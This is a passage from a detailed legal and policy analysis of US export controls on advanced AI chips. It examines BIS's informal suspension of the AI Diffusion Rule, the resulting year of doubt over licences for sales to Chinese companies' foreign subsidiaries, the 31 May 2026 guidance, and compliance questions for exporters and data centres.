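According to Pillsbury, GAO confirmed after the decision that BIS had not submitted the press release to Congress, and BIS did not say whether it would. BIS issued its guidance on Chinese-owned companies nineteen days after the decision. It did not formally rescind most of the AI Diffusion Rule until November.

Congress has developed a workaround for rules that agencies don't submit. When GAO concludes that an agency's action is a rule, a member can put the opinion in the Congressional Record, and Congress treats the date of publication as the date of submission. Warren put GAO's opinion on the announcement in the Record on 18 May (Congressional Record, 2026). This allowed members to introduce a resolution against the announcement, but none appears to have done so.

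A resolution would have had little chance. On 13 May, one day after GAO's decision, senators voted 52 to 48 against taking up a resolution on the consumer-finance bureau's withdrawal of a rule about military families, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). President Trump would also have had to sign a measure against his own administration's policy. A resolution must also pass both chambers. In 2012, the House voted 250 to 164 to disapprove a health department policy on welfare waivers that GAO had found to be a rule, but the Senate took no further action, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *GAO CRA Opinions and Related Action on Joint Resolutions of Disapproval* (2025).

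The Act also lets Congress reject a rule only as a whole, so Congress could not have used it to keep the relief for Polish and Malaysian buyers while ending it for Chinese subsidiaries.

Warren instead used her right under the Export Control Reform Act to demand information from BIS. In a letter of 23 July 2026, described in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), she complained that Kessler had not confirmed whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement. She asked for documents by 7 August.

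### How BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule

Six months after the press release, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in a much more orderly way. The rule is BIS's 50 percent ownership test for end-user controls. BIS adds the stakes of listed owners together, so the rule covers a company if one listed firm owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent. The restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed firm owns half of company A, and company A owns half of company B, the rule covers both, even though the listed firm's share of B is only a quarter.

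This suspension, too, began informally. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the Treasury secretary revealed it in a Fox Business interview on 30 October 2025, and the White House confirmed it in one sentence of a fact sheet two days later. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then filed a final rule, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), with the Federal Register on 10 November. The rule took effect that day and was published on 12 November.

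| | AI Diffusion Rule | Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the suspension | Press release | Final rule |
| What BIS suspended | Enforcement of the rule | All of the rule's changes to five named parts of the EAR |
| Start | 13 May 2025, by implication | 10 November 2025 |
| End | Not stated | 9 November 2026, unless extended |
| What would follow | A replacement at some later date | The same changes would return automatically |
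| Legal authority | Not stated | Sections 1753 and 1754 of the Export Control Reform Act |

For exporters, the most useful difference is that BIS stayed every change the Affiliates Rule had made, which put the earlier text back into operation. If it had done the same with the AI Diffusion Rule, it would have suspended both the worldwide licence requirement and the deletion from § 744.23. A company shipping from the United States in June 2025 would then have known that it needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but not to supply a Malaysian-owned company there.

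BIS would not have needed much time. It issued the stay eleven days after the Treasury secretary's interview, without taking comments, and the stay fills less than two pages of the Federal Register. In the preamble, BIS refers to a dozen numbered instructions for restoring the suspended text that are missing from the published document, but the start and end dates are clear.

The stay also gave Congress something definite to vote on. On 5 March 2026, Warren and ten other senators introduced a resolution to disapprove the stay, without first having to ask GAO whether it was a rule. The U.S. Senate's *S. J. Res. 112* (2026) records that supporters used a petition to force the resolution out of committee on 30 April. It does not seem to have reached a floor vote.

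Exporters knew that the restrictions would return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted. BIS filed an extension on 5 November and published it on 9 November, the last day of the original stay. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the US-China trade truce. On the same day, China's commerce ministry said it would extend its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The ministry attributed this to an understanding reached in the eighth round of trade talks.

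The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in 2025 that it would use the year to keep evaluating the risks from unlisted affiliates. In the extension, it reported no results from that evaluation and said it had still not considered the public comments on the original rule. The new end date is also slightly ambiguous, because BIS wrote in the summary that the suspension runs "through" 10 January 2027 but in the operative part that it runs "until" that date. A careful exporter would therefore assume that the restrictions could return on the 10th.

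## Why the doubt lasted a year without public correction

BIS took 383 days, from 13 May 2025 to 31 May 2026, to say whether exporters still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. By comparison, it took eleven days to put the suspension of the Affiliates Rule into proper legal form.

Some reports give a longer period, such as the "18-month enforcement gap" in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). That figure may come from *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure*, in which Warren and Kim complained that the administration had failed to update export rules "over the last year and a half". The correct figure is about twelve and a half months, because the longer period includes months before May 2025, when nobody disputed that sales to these subsidiaries needed a licence.

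Few people may have noticed the problem for most of that time. BIS wrote in its guidance that it had received questions about the subsidiaries "recently", and the earliest specific claim that a company had asked about them is from spring 2026.

### Sales that produced no application

BIS learns of most controlled sales from licence applications. A server maker that thinks it needs no licence doesn't apply, so licensing officers never hear of the sale. Enforcement analysts could have found some of these sales in export records, but only by looking up the parent company of each foreign buyer. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told Congress that his enforcement officials already had more cases and leads than they could handle.

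The licence applications that BIS did receive may have falsely reassured it about compliance. Hawkins reports in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (Bloomberg, 5 June 2026) that some companies kept applying for licences, for example to ship advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. Only companies that believed the requirement still existed would have applied, so an official who judged compliance from their applications would have concluded that exporters understood the rule. This is an inference from how licensing works, and no BIS official has described the year this way.

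### Regulations that looked stricter than the policy

The gap was not apparent from reading the EAR alone. The worldwide clause in § 742.6 still required a licence to send a ".a" chip to anyone abroad, Chinese-owned or not. To see the problem, a reader had to read that clause alongside the press release and then notice that BIS had removed ".a" chips from § 744.23. An official who checked only whether the EAR covered Chinese subsidiaries would have found that it did.

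Exporters knew they couldn't rely on the text as written, because BIS had said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but they had to guess how much of it BIS had given up. Greenberg Traurig's alert, in the version on Mondaq, referred to "industry-wide confusion" and warned that companies might have broken the rules inadvertently. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who works on technology and national security, also blamed BIS for not saying clearly which rules it had stopped enforcing. The mismatch between text and policy is easy to document, but both comments date from after the guidance, so they don't show that companies were confused in, say, September 2025.

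A company with doubts may have struggled to get an informal answer. Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025) cited sources who said the bureau had stifled communication with industry, failed to issue expected rules and pushed out experts. Their complaints were about export licensing in general, not Chinese subsidiaries in particular.

### Private letters to the largest sellers

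Nvidia was best placed to get the question settled, but it had no need to. Its letter from the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement regardless of the general rule. Hawkins reports that AMD also faced its own controls on sales to Chinese customers anywhere in the world. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company knew of the argument that the general requirement had lapsed, but that the argument did not apply to Nvidia's direct shipments. It applied to the companies that build Nvidia and AMD chips into servers, which is how most buyers get the chips.

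The letter did not restrict Nvidia's sales to server makers without a Chinese parent. Nvidia could therefore comply fully without anyone having to decide whether those server makers needed licences for their own sales to Chinese subsidiaries.

The letters may also have reassured BIS. If officials saw the problem mainly as Nvidia selling to China, they could have believed they had dealt with it in April 2025. The letters and what they covered are well documented, but there is no evidence of how they affected officials' thinking.

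### Replacement rules that BIS drafted but did not issue

BIS had promised in May 2025 to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Hawkins, the administration twice drafted rules that would have settled the matter, but issued neither. One of the drafts may have been the plan to restrict exports of Nvidia chips to Malaysia and Thailand, which was reported in July 2025 and recalled by Asia Times a year later. A licence requirement for those two countries would have covered Chinese subsidiaries there as well as other companies.

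Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS submitted a later draft, a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", for White House review on 26 February 2026. The reviewing office announced on 13 March that BIS had withdrawn it. BIS had said in its published regulatory agenda that it intended to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and create "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad. The reason for the withdrawal is unclear. Transport Topics reported that spring that the administration was still considering a new framework.

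Officials probably saw little reason to publish an explanation of the old text because they expected a replacement within a few weeks, and the second draft would have renewed that expectation. This is also an inference, but a lack of time can't account for the delay, since BIS published five short paragraphs of guidance within two days of coming under pressure.

BIS was also publishing little on other subjects. In a letter dated 29 July 2026 on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Elizabeth Warren counted only four Federal Register updates from the agency that year, which she called the lowest number in 24 years.

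### Who had a reason to speak up

A server maker that was selling to Chinese subsidiaries without a licence would have gained nothing by publicizing its reasoning, because that would have attracted competitors and then BIS. Its customers had the same interest in silence, and its lawyers had a duty of confidentiality. If it asked BIS for a formal opinion, it risked getting an answer it didn't want, after which it could hardly claim to have misunderstood the rule.

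Officials had their own reason to keep quiet, because pointing out the gap meant saying that the administration had accidentally relaxed its controls on China. Hawkins found Trump officials and export-control practitioners who believed the requirement had not been in effect but had said so only in private. This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, because people who never noticed the gap would also have said nothing.

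A server maker that turned away a Chinese customer because it thought it needed a licence, and then lost the order to a rival, would have had a reason to complain to BIS. Neither the Reuters nor the Bloomberg report mentions such a complaint. This is slight evidence against a large and open trade, though companies often don't know what their rivals are selling.

### "The floodgates have quietly opened"

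An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened", dated Friday, 29 May 2026, made the question public. According to Hawkins, people outside the administration wrote it, and it spread rapidly across the government. It caused confusion and anger in the White House and Congress. BIS posted its guidance that Sunday, in what Rosenbaum and Levitt called "a rare weekend release".

According to the memo, the May 2025 announcement had opened two gaps. One allowed Chinese companies to buy servers with the most advanced chips in most countries outside China. The other allowed them to have factories in Taiwan or South Korea make advanced chips for them. As a result, in the memo's words, the United States "effectively now has no restrictions" on Chinese companies' access to the best AI chips.

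This was an exaggeration even under the memo's legal theory. Exporters still needed a licence to ship Blackwell chips to China itself, and Nvidia and AMD needed one to sell directly to Chinese subsidiaries. A Chinese company that relied on the gap would have had to find a willing server maker and run the equipment abroad. But the narrower argument about subsidiaries had a basis in the text of the EAR, and Hawkins reports that some officials thought such sales had been legal until the Sunday guidance.

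BIS rejected that view. A BIS official told Bloomberg that the loophole had never existed and that any company that shipped chips to these customers without a licence had broken the law. But John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the guidance in a statement published by his committee and praised the administration for closing "this loophole" (Moolenaar, 2026).

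### The alleged advisory opinion

The memo's most serious claim was that BIS gave a company a "written advisory opinion" in spring 2026 confirming that it needed no licence to ship advanced AI chips to Chinese customers in most countries. The memo offered no evidence for this and, as far as Hawkins reported, did not name the company.

The BIS official said this was false. When Bloomberg asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication, the official said the agency was reviewing its records. The denial therefore covered a formal advisory opinion but not, for example, an email from a licensing officer. BIS can also return a licence application because the sale needs no licence, and a company might loosely call that notice an opinion. Nothing published shows that BIS sent one in this case. The official may have answered carefully only because BIS handles tens of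 thousands of applications a year and could not be sure what its staff had written.

Warren's later request was broad enough to cover these possibilities. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she asked for any advisory opinion, is-informed letter "or other written communication" since 13 May 2025 about whether companies needed licences for these sales.

Such a document would give the company that received it a strong defence against a penalty. It would also show that someone at BIS had considered the question before the memo appeared and reached the opposite conclusion from the one BIS published, which would make the silence of the previous months look less like an oversight. Without a document or a named recipient, though, the claim is an anonymous allegation that the agency has denied, and the legal argument for a lapse doesn't depend on it.

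### How many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought

Nobody has published a count of sales to Chinese subsidiaries during the disputed year, and the available estimates differ enormously.

The highest estimate comes from a chip-industry source "with deep supply-chain knowledge", quoted by Freifeld and Potkin on 31 May, who put the number of chips exported in the hundreds of thousands. Freifeld and Potkin reported that the number was unclear, and they do not explain how the source reached the estimate, though the source may well have been in a position to know. McGuire said on social media the same day that Chinese companies had been buying the chips, "very likely at scale", but gave no figure.

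Other accounts are more cautious. Hawkins, who had sources inside the administration, wrote five days later that it was unclear whether any such sales had taken place and that officials were still looking into it. In July Politico reported that Beijing might have gained access to "thousands" of high-end chips because of an oversight, a passage Warren quoted in her letter of 29 July. The gap between thousands and hundreds of thousands is so wide that the two reports corroborate each other only on the possibility that sales occurred.

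If a server with eight chips costs $300,000 to $500,000, the higher figure of 200,000 chips would cost roughly $7.5 billion to $12.5 billion. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, says that $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. At that rate, 200,000 chips would need at least 300 to 500 megawatts. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Nvidia makes millions of data-centre chips a year and could have supplied that many, and buyers could have spread them over several countries. But the purchases would have been among the largest in the region, and it would be surprising if they had left no trace in company accounts or trade data.

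Nvidia dismissed the loophole as a "social media story" and said its partners had consistently acted as though it did not exist. The statement deserves some weight, because Nvidia talks to the server makers and would probably have heard if those companies had changed their policy on Chinese buyers. But Nvidia also had an obvious interest in saying so, since large sales to Chinese subsidiaries would have invited tighter rules. Nor does it see every resale, and the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly deceived even the server maker's own auditors. The continuing licence applications for Alibaba are better evidence for Nvidia's account than its own statement, although they show only what the cautious companies did.

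Many commentators treated large sales as an established fact. Asia Times wrote in June that Chinese firms had "grabbed the opportunity" and bought Nvidia chips in large quantities. Its only figure came from Reuters, which had a single source, but Asia Times attributed it to "industry estimates". It also quoted a Chinese columnist writing as "Little Chunping", who said, without identifying any buyers, that subsidiaries had bought Blackwell chips "in full compliance" and without licences.

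FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief by a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, offered two indirect arguments that sales had taken place. The first was that BIS had said in the guidance that data centres could keep using chips they already had, but an agency that didn't know whether there had been any sales might have included that assurance as a precaution. The second was that orders from Southeast Asia had surged. They would have surged anyway, because foreign-owned data centres were buying servers to rent to Chinese customers, which needed no licence.

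David Feith, a former National Security Council official, was slightly more guarded, telling senators in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) that Chinese companies had "apparently" been getting advanced chips through the gap for months. He also suggested that they might have shown little interest in licensed H200s because they already had access to better chips, including through purchases abroad. China's restrictions on importing H200s explain the low sales at least as well.

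### Other routes to the same chips

Investigators have since found a good deal of evidence that Chinese companies use chips that they can't buy at home. Most of it says little about purchases by subsidiaries, because there were several ways to get access to a Blackwell chip in late 2025:

| Route | Licence needed, according to BIS? | Licence needed if the requirement had lapsed? |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers take the chip into China | Yes | Yes |
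| A Chinese company rents it from a foreign-owned data centre abroad | Generally no | Generally no |
| A Chinese company's US subsidiary buys it and keeps it in the United States | No, because nothing is exported | No, because nothing is exported |
| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys it from a server maker | Yes | No |

The dispute about the May 2025 announcement affects only purchases like those in the last row. In November 2026, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reported that researchers had detected signs of Blackwell chips in models from Chinese developers. The developers could have trained these models on smuggled, rented or purchased chips, so the finding doesn't show how they got access to them. The same month, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that at least two of Nvidia's customers in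 California had Chinese owners. Those purchases needed no export licence as long as the chips stayed in the United States.

Smuggling estimates are easy to confuse with the Reuters figure because they are similar in size. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip with less than half the TPP of a B200, so the median equals roughly 290,000 B200s. All of this equipment needed a licence under any reading of the rules, because it went to China.

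There is also strong evidence that Chinese companies rented computing power abroad. Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and others were training models in other companies' data centres outside China. ByteDance also used a foreign cloud partner for a large project in Malaysia, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. These companies might have bought more chips directly if they had been confident that their subsidiaries could do so, which suggests they thought purchases were still barred, or at least risky. But renting has other advantages, such as avoiding the cost of building a data centre, and a company could both rent and buy.

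The legal status of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is less clear. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald explains that this was generally legal if neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. He notes that Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, also found signs that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

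If Megaspeed did have a Chinese parent, its purchases after May 2025 were the kind of sale in dispute. But it had been buying since 2023, and the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies was clearly in force from November of that year. Megaspeed presented itself as Singaporean throughout, so it was not relying on a gap that opened in 2025. The company denies smuggling.

C4ADS traced restricted chips into China through university purchases and shipments via Vietnam, India and Malaysia, but did not list unlicensed sales to subsidiaries as a route. Grunewald describes renting and smuggling as the two main ways Chinese companies get restricted chips. These findings make it less likely that subsidiaries bought hundreds of thousands of chips. They are weaker evidence against smaller purchases, because C4ADS was looking for chips that ended up in China and would not have found a server bought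 openly for a data centre in Malaysia.

Congress has not settled the matter either. In his prepared testimony for a House hearing on 14 July, Kessler listed BIS's recent enforcement cases but did not mention the subsidiaries. According to Legis1, Bill Huizenga, a Republican, pressed him on why the guidance appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had already obtained. Legis1 described the issue as unresolved.

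At least some server makers probably sold to Chinese subsidiaries without a licence. Demand was strong, sellers could argue from the text that they didn't need one, and some practitioners accepted that argument. This judgement is based on incentives, since no such buyer, seller or shipment has been publicly identified. The estimate of hundreds of thousands still comes from one unnamed person.

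## What the guidance of 31 May 2026 said and did

The BIS guidance is one page long. Most of it explains whether exporters still needed a licence to sell ".a" chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Two short passages at the end matter more to anyone who had already sold or bought such chips.

### The text, paragraph by paragraph

BIS began by restating the headquarters-based licence requirement for advanced computing items, mentioning only exports. But the clause it relied on also covers reexports and transfers within a country, and Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) reads the guidance as applying to all three. A distributor reselling servers inside Malaysia should therefore not assume that the omission exempts it.

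In the second paragraph, BIS wrote that the requirement began in November 2023 and that the AI Diffusion Rule "transferred" it, for ".a" items, from § 744.23 to § 742.6. "Transferred" implies that the same requirement stayed in force, whereas someone who thinks it lapsed would say that BIS deleted it and wrote a different one elsewhere. BIS did not mention that the requirement lost its knowledge condition in the move.

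In the third paragraph, BIS answered "yes" to the question it had received, whether the 2023 requirement "is still being enforced" for these sales. It also said that, as a matter of law, the licence requirement "continues to apply" everywhere outside the United States under the worldwide clause in § 742.6. BIS reasoned that because the requirement is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, the non-enforcement policy does not cover sales of items for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. BIS would therefore enforce the worldwide clause against sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, but not against sales to a Malaysian-owned company in the same city.

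The split leaves unclear the status of the 2023 controls on ordinary local buyers in countries such as Saudi Arabia, which is not in D:5. The worldwide clause had also absorbed these controls, and they too predate the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS didn't mention them when it set the limits of the policy. Baker McKenzie (2026) summarised the policy as applying to any destination outside D:5 and Macau if the buyer has no headquarters or parent in those places. Taken literally, that would let a Saudi company buy Blackwell servers without a licence. BIS almost certainly did not intend this, since the question it was answering was based on the assumption that the older country controls applied.

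BIS told exporters to keep applying for licences unless they could use one of the limited set of licence exceptions that § 740.2(a)(9)(ii) of the EAR allows for advanced chips. These will seldom cover an ordinary sale of data-centre servers, because the AI Diffusion Rule's broad exceptions for allies and small orders exclude Chinese subsidiaries.

BIS ended the guidance by referring readers to § 764.5 for self-disclosure and to part 748 for licence applications. Greenberg Traurig thought the self-disclosure reference might mean that enforcement officials would look more closely at past sales. BIS would have had little reason to include it if it were sure that nobody had sold without a licence, though the reference may be routine.

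### The FAQ of 17 June

Seventeen days later BIS added a one-question FAQ on whether the guidance covered only chips and computers in the ".a" entries or also the related ".z" entries. *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) states that the guidance covers ".a" chips and every other advanced computing item that contains one. BIS gave the example of 5A002.z.1.a, which is in the part of the control list for encryption equipment.

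The question was reasonable because BIS had defined advanced computing items broadly in the guidance but framed the crucial answer around ".a" items. A product containing an advanced chip may instead be classified by its encryption functions. Without the FAQ, a seller might have argued that the requirement did not cover such a product, even though it covered the chip alone.

BIS did not explain anything else in the FAQ, such as which data centres qualified for relief. According to Elizabeth Warren's July letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, BIS first posted the file under a name that referred to the foundry due diligence rule and later renamed it without explanation.

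### Clarification or change

A BIS spokesperson told Freifeld and Potkin that the guidance clarified licence requirements dating from 2023. If that is right, the guidance created no new duty, and exporters who had sold to Chinese subsidiaries without a licence since May 2025 had broken the rules at the time.

People familiar with the talks told Hawkins that some Trump officials and practitioners privately disagreed and thought the requirement was not in effect until BIS published its position. But guidance cannot amend the EAR. If no requirement had existed on 30 May, a document on BIS's website could not have created one on 31 May, and exporters could have kept selling until a new rule appeared. The law firms that wrote about the guidance told clients they could not do so.

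Their view makes more sense as a claim about enforcement. The worldwide clause was in the EAR throughout. BIS told its staff in May 2025 not to enforce it, and a year later said that this instruction did not cover Chinese-owned buyers. An agency can narrow an informal policy informally, so on this account the guidance did change something on 31 May. But a seller in late 2025 still lacked a licence that the text of the EAR required. Its defence would be that BIS had promised not to enforce that text, which is a weaker defence than compliance.

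One weakness in BIS's account is that the 2023 requirement depended on the exporter's knowledge, while the one BIS says it is enforcing does not. Hogan Lovells concludes that BIS could bring cases over ".a" items on a strict-liability basis. Baker McKenzie, by contrast, says the non-enforcement policy in effect restores the 2023 end-user control, which would also restore the knowledge condition.

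This difference determines whether a seller committed a violation when its customer concealed a parent company in Beijing. BIS cited § 742.6, so exporters would be wise to assume strict liability from now on. A seller deceived in an earlier sale could point out that strict liability was new in the AI Diffusion Rule, and that BIS described its policy as not enforcing that rule's "new compliance requirements".

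### A server maker that sold in late 2025

Suppose that in November 2025 a server maker shipped Blackwell servers from California to a Beijing company's Malaysian subsidiary. The server maker knew who the parent was and concluded from the May 2025 announcement that it needed no licence.

| | If the requirement continued throughout | If BIS had suspended enforcement until 31 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
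| Did the sale break the EAR? | Yes | On paper, but under a promise not to enforce |
| Can BIS impose a civil penalty? | Yes, unless the seller lacked fair notice | Doubtful |
| Can prosecutors prove a crime? | Only if the seller knew the sale was unlawful | Almost certainly not |
| What about the same sale in July 2026? | A violation | A violation that BIS has said it will pursue |

Even if BIS is right about the law, it might not be able to punish the seller. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the EPA's reading of a rule on disposing of toxic chemicals but threw out the fine, because the company could not have worked out that reading from the rule and the agency's public statements. The EPA's own offices had disagreed about what the rule meant, which weakened its case. A server maker could make a similar argument, citing the press reports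 that some Trump officials thought these sales were legal. Those reports would be stronger evidence if any of the officials worked at BIS, but Hawkins does not say whether they did.

BIS would reply that the seller had several warnings. The 2023 requirement was well known, the press release included a promise to keep American AI technology from adversaries, and BIS advised exporters the same day to find out who owned their customers. But none of these was a plain statement that the sale needed a licence.

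A better warning came on 15 January 2026, too late for the November sale. In its rule on the H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it was keeping the presumption of denial for exports to Chinese-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries outside China. The rule appeared in the Federal Register, and publication there legally counts as notice to everyone. The passage concerns how BIS judges applications, not who has to apply. But the rule was mainly about ".a" chips, and BIS would have had little reason to keep a presumption of denial for licences that nobody needed. A seller that shipped in March 2026 therefore has a noticeably weaker fair-notice defence than one that shipped in November 2025, and a seller that shipped after 31 May has almost none.

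A criminal case over the November sale would be hard to bring, because an honest misreading of the EAR is a defence. The seller's files could undermine that defence if they showed that its lawyers had advised that the sale needed a licence, or that the company had applied for a licence for the same customer, been told that approval was unlikely and then shipped anyway.

### Whether to self-disclose

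The EAR do not require the server maker to report the sale. Crowell & Moring advised companies with possible past violations to check whether they were eligible to disclose under § 764.5, and Greenberg Traurig suggested reviewing recent transactions and distributor relationships first.

A company gets credit for disclosing a sale only if it tells BIS before BIS learns of the sale from someone else. The risk of discovery is high, because the seller had hidden nothing, so the export record probably names the buyer, and officials were already looking for such sales in June. But a company that discloses gives BIS a case it might not otherwise have built, and the conduct may not be punishable.

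The server maker can disclose the sale under Section 764.5 and argue in the same letter that it needed no licence, because the section is open to any company that believes it may have violated the EAR. Disclosure is more appealing to a company that still has to maintain the servers, because it cannot knowingly service illegally exported goods without permission from BIS, and asking for permission reveals the sale anyway. A company that made one small sale in 2025 and has no continuing obligations could more reasonably rely on its fair-notice defence, though the risk would last until late 2030.

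### Relief for data centres

The buyer's problem is General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to sell, buy, finance, move, store, use, dispose of or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. Before 31 May, the operator of a data centre in Malaysia might honestly have thought that its servers had arrived lawfully. After BIS said that such sales had always needed a licence, an operator that knew it had a Chinese parent and that nobody had obtained a licence could no longer think so, and every further day it ran the servers might have been a violation.

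BIS dealt with this by writing that "bona fide operators of data centers" did not have to stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of advanced computing items because of the guidance. Hogan Lovells and Baker McKenzie both read this as relief from General Prohibition 10, and the four activities match four of the verbs in that prohibition. The relief does not list selling, buying, financing or moving the goods. An operator can therefore run its servers, repair them and eventually scrap them, but it would be unwise to sell them or ship them to a sister company in another country, and a bank that lends against them has no express protection.

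BIS did not define a "bona fide" operator. An operator that used false papers to hide its parent presumably would not qualify. Beyond that, several ordinary arrangements are uncertain:

- A Chinese subsidiary may own the servers and rent space in a building run by a Malaysian company. Either could claim to be the operator.
- The server maker may service the machines under warranty. BIS allowed operators to continue "servicing", but it did not say whether this protects an outside firm that does the work, let alone the firm that made the unlicensed sale.
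- The operator must be "otherwise engaged in activities consistent with the EAR". If an unlicensed purchase counted against it, the relief would exclude many of the companies that need it, so "otherwise" probably sets that purchase aside.

The relief also covers only what the operator already has, so a new server for the same hall is a new export and needs its own licence. Baker McKenzie advised operators to reassess their obligations whenever they take on clients, add capacity or change what they offer, and to bear in mind BIS's May 2025 policy statement on training AI models for Chinese companies.

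The relief lasts "until further notice", and Rosenbaum and Levitt noted that BIS gave no timeline for saying more. A data centre operator may expect to use its servers for several years, but BIS can end the relief by posting another document. Like the May 2025 announcement, the relief is an informal statement that BIS won't apply a rule still in the EAR. By GAO's reasoning about that announcement, BIS might have had to submit this part of the guidance to Congress as well.

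FDD, the think tank that favours tighter controls, objected that the relief lets companies keep using chips they obtained without a licence, and urged the Commerce Department to begin revoking their access. Revoking access would remove the reward for buying during the disputed year, but BIS cannot switch off servers in Malaysia. It could make American suppliers stop maintaining them, but it would then have to defend its reading of the rules against operators that had bought openly and in good faith.

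### Checking who owns the buyer

Before shipping, an exporter has to identify the end user, trace its ownership to the ultimate parent, and find out where both are headquartered. Checking the delivery address and the headquarters of the company that places the order isn't enough. Crowell & Moring recommended an analysis of ultimate beneficial ownership, meaning the people or companies that own the customer once any holding companies are set aside.

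BIS had suggested in May 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, that exporters check the customer's incorporation date and address, obtain a certificate describing the end user and intended use, and ask the data centre for a written attestation, verifying it independently if possible. For ".a" items, a false certificate would not prevent a violation under the strict-liability reading, though it should reduce the penalty.

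The exporter's knowledge still matters for the weaker ".b" items, which remain under § 744.23. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), BIS increasingly emphasizes the full definition of knowledge, under which a seller that notices signs of a Chinese parent and doesn't ask about them may count as having known.

Most ownership chains are easy to follow if the buyer cooperates. Some are not:

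| Buyer | Does the headquarters test apply? |
|---|---|
| Subsidiary of a group incorporated in the Cayman Islands and run from Hangzhou | Yes, because the test depends on headquarters, not on the place of incorporation |
| Company that moved its registered office from Shenzhen to Singapore but kept its management in China | Probably, though BIS did not define "headquartered" in the guidance |
| Singapore company owned personally by a Chinese citizen and run from Singapore | Apparently not, because an individual is not a parent company |
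| Joint venture owned equally by a Malaysian company and a Beijing company | Unclear |
| Malaysian company that a Beijing company acquires after the servers arrive | Yes for new deliveries; probably not for the existing servers, since the end user is the same |

The joint venture is a hard case because it is unclear whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent. Baker McKenzie notes that companies raised this question in 2023, and that BIS arguably prolonged the debate by referring to entities that "have ultimate parent companies" in D:5 or Macau. "Companies" may be plural only because "entities" is. If a company can have several ultimate parents, a Beijing partner with half the shares brings the joint venture under the rule. If it can have only one, BIS has published no ownership percentage or test of control for deciding which partner it is. A cautious exporter would apply for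 a licence or ask for an advisory opinion.

The uncertainty now affects more companies. As Morrison Foerster explain, the November 2026 rule uses the same headquarters wording to decide which customers of a data centre count towards its limit on remote computing. So an operator may have to trace its tenants' parent companies as well as its own.

### What BIS left alone

The guidance settled BIS's position on direct sales to Chinese subsidiaries. It did not deal with several neighbouring matters:

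- Chips already delivered. BIS did not order anyone to return them or to report where they were.
- Foundries. BIS did not say whether chip factories still had to check their customers, which Freifeld and Potkin reported as a second gap on the day the guidance came out.
- Rented computing. A Chinese company could still rent time on servers in a data centre without a Chinese parent, and BIS did not restrict large arrangements of this kind until November.
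- Independent middlemen. A distributor in Singapore with no Chinese parent could still buy servers without a licence for its own stock.

The gap for middlemen is mostly a problem of enforcement. The distributor needs a licence to resell to a Chinese subsidiary. The original sale probably needs one too if the distributor is only passing the goods along, because BIS wrote of items that are "for" Chinese-owned companies. But the manufacturer may not know where the servers will end up, and the distributor may be a small company with little to lose. FDD criticised BIS for not requiring chip producers to make sure their products do not reach Chinese subsidiaries this way.

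### Reactions

Republicans in Congress mostly welcomed the guidance. Moolenaar argued that a Chinese company anywhere in the world is subject to China's national security laws, and so should never get chips that its parent may not buy. He also promoted his SCALE Act, which would write an export-control standard for chips into law. In August he thanked Kessler for the guidance but asked him to confirm that the foundry rule was still in effect. Young Kim, another Republican, had raised the subject at the July hearing, according to the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026).

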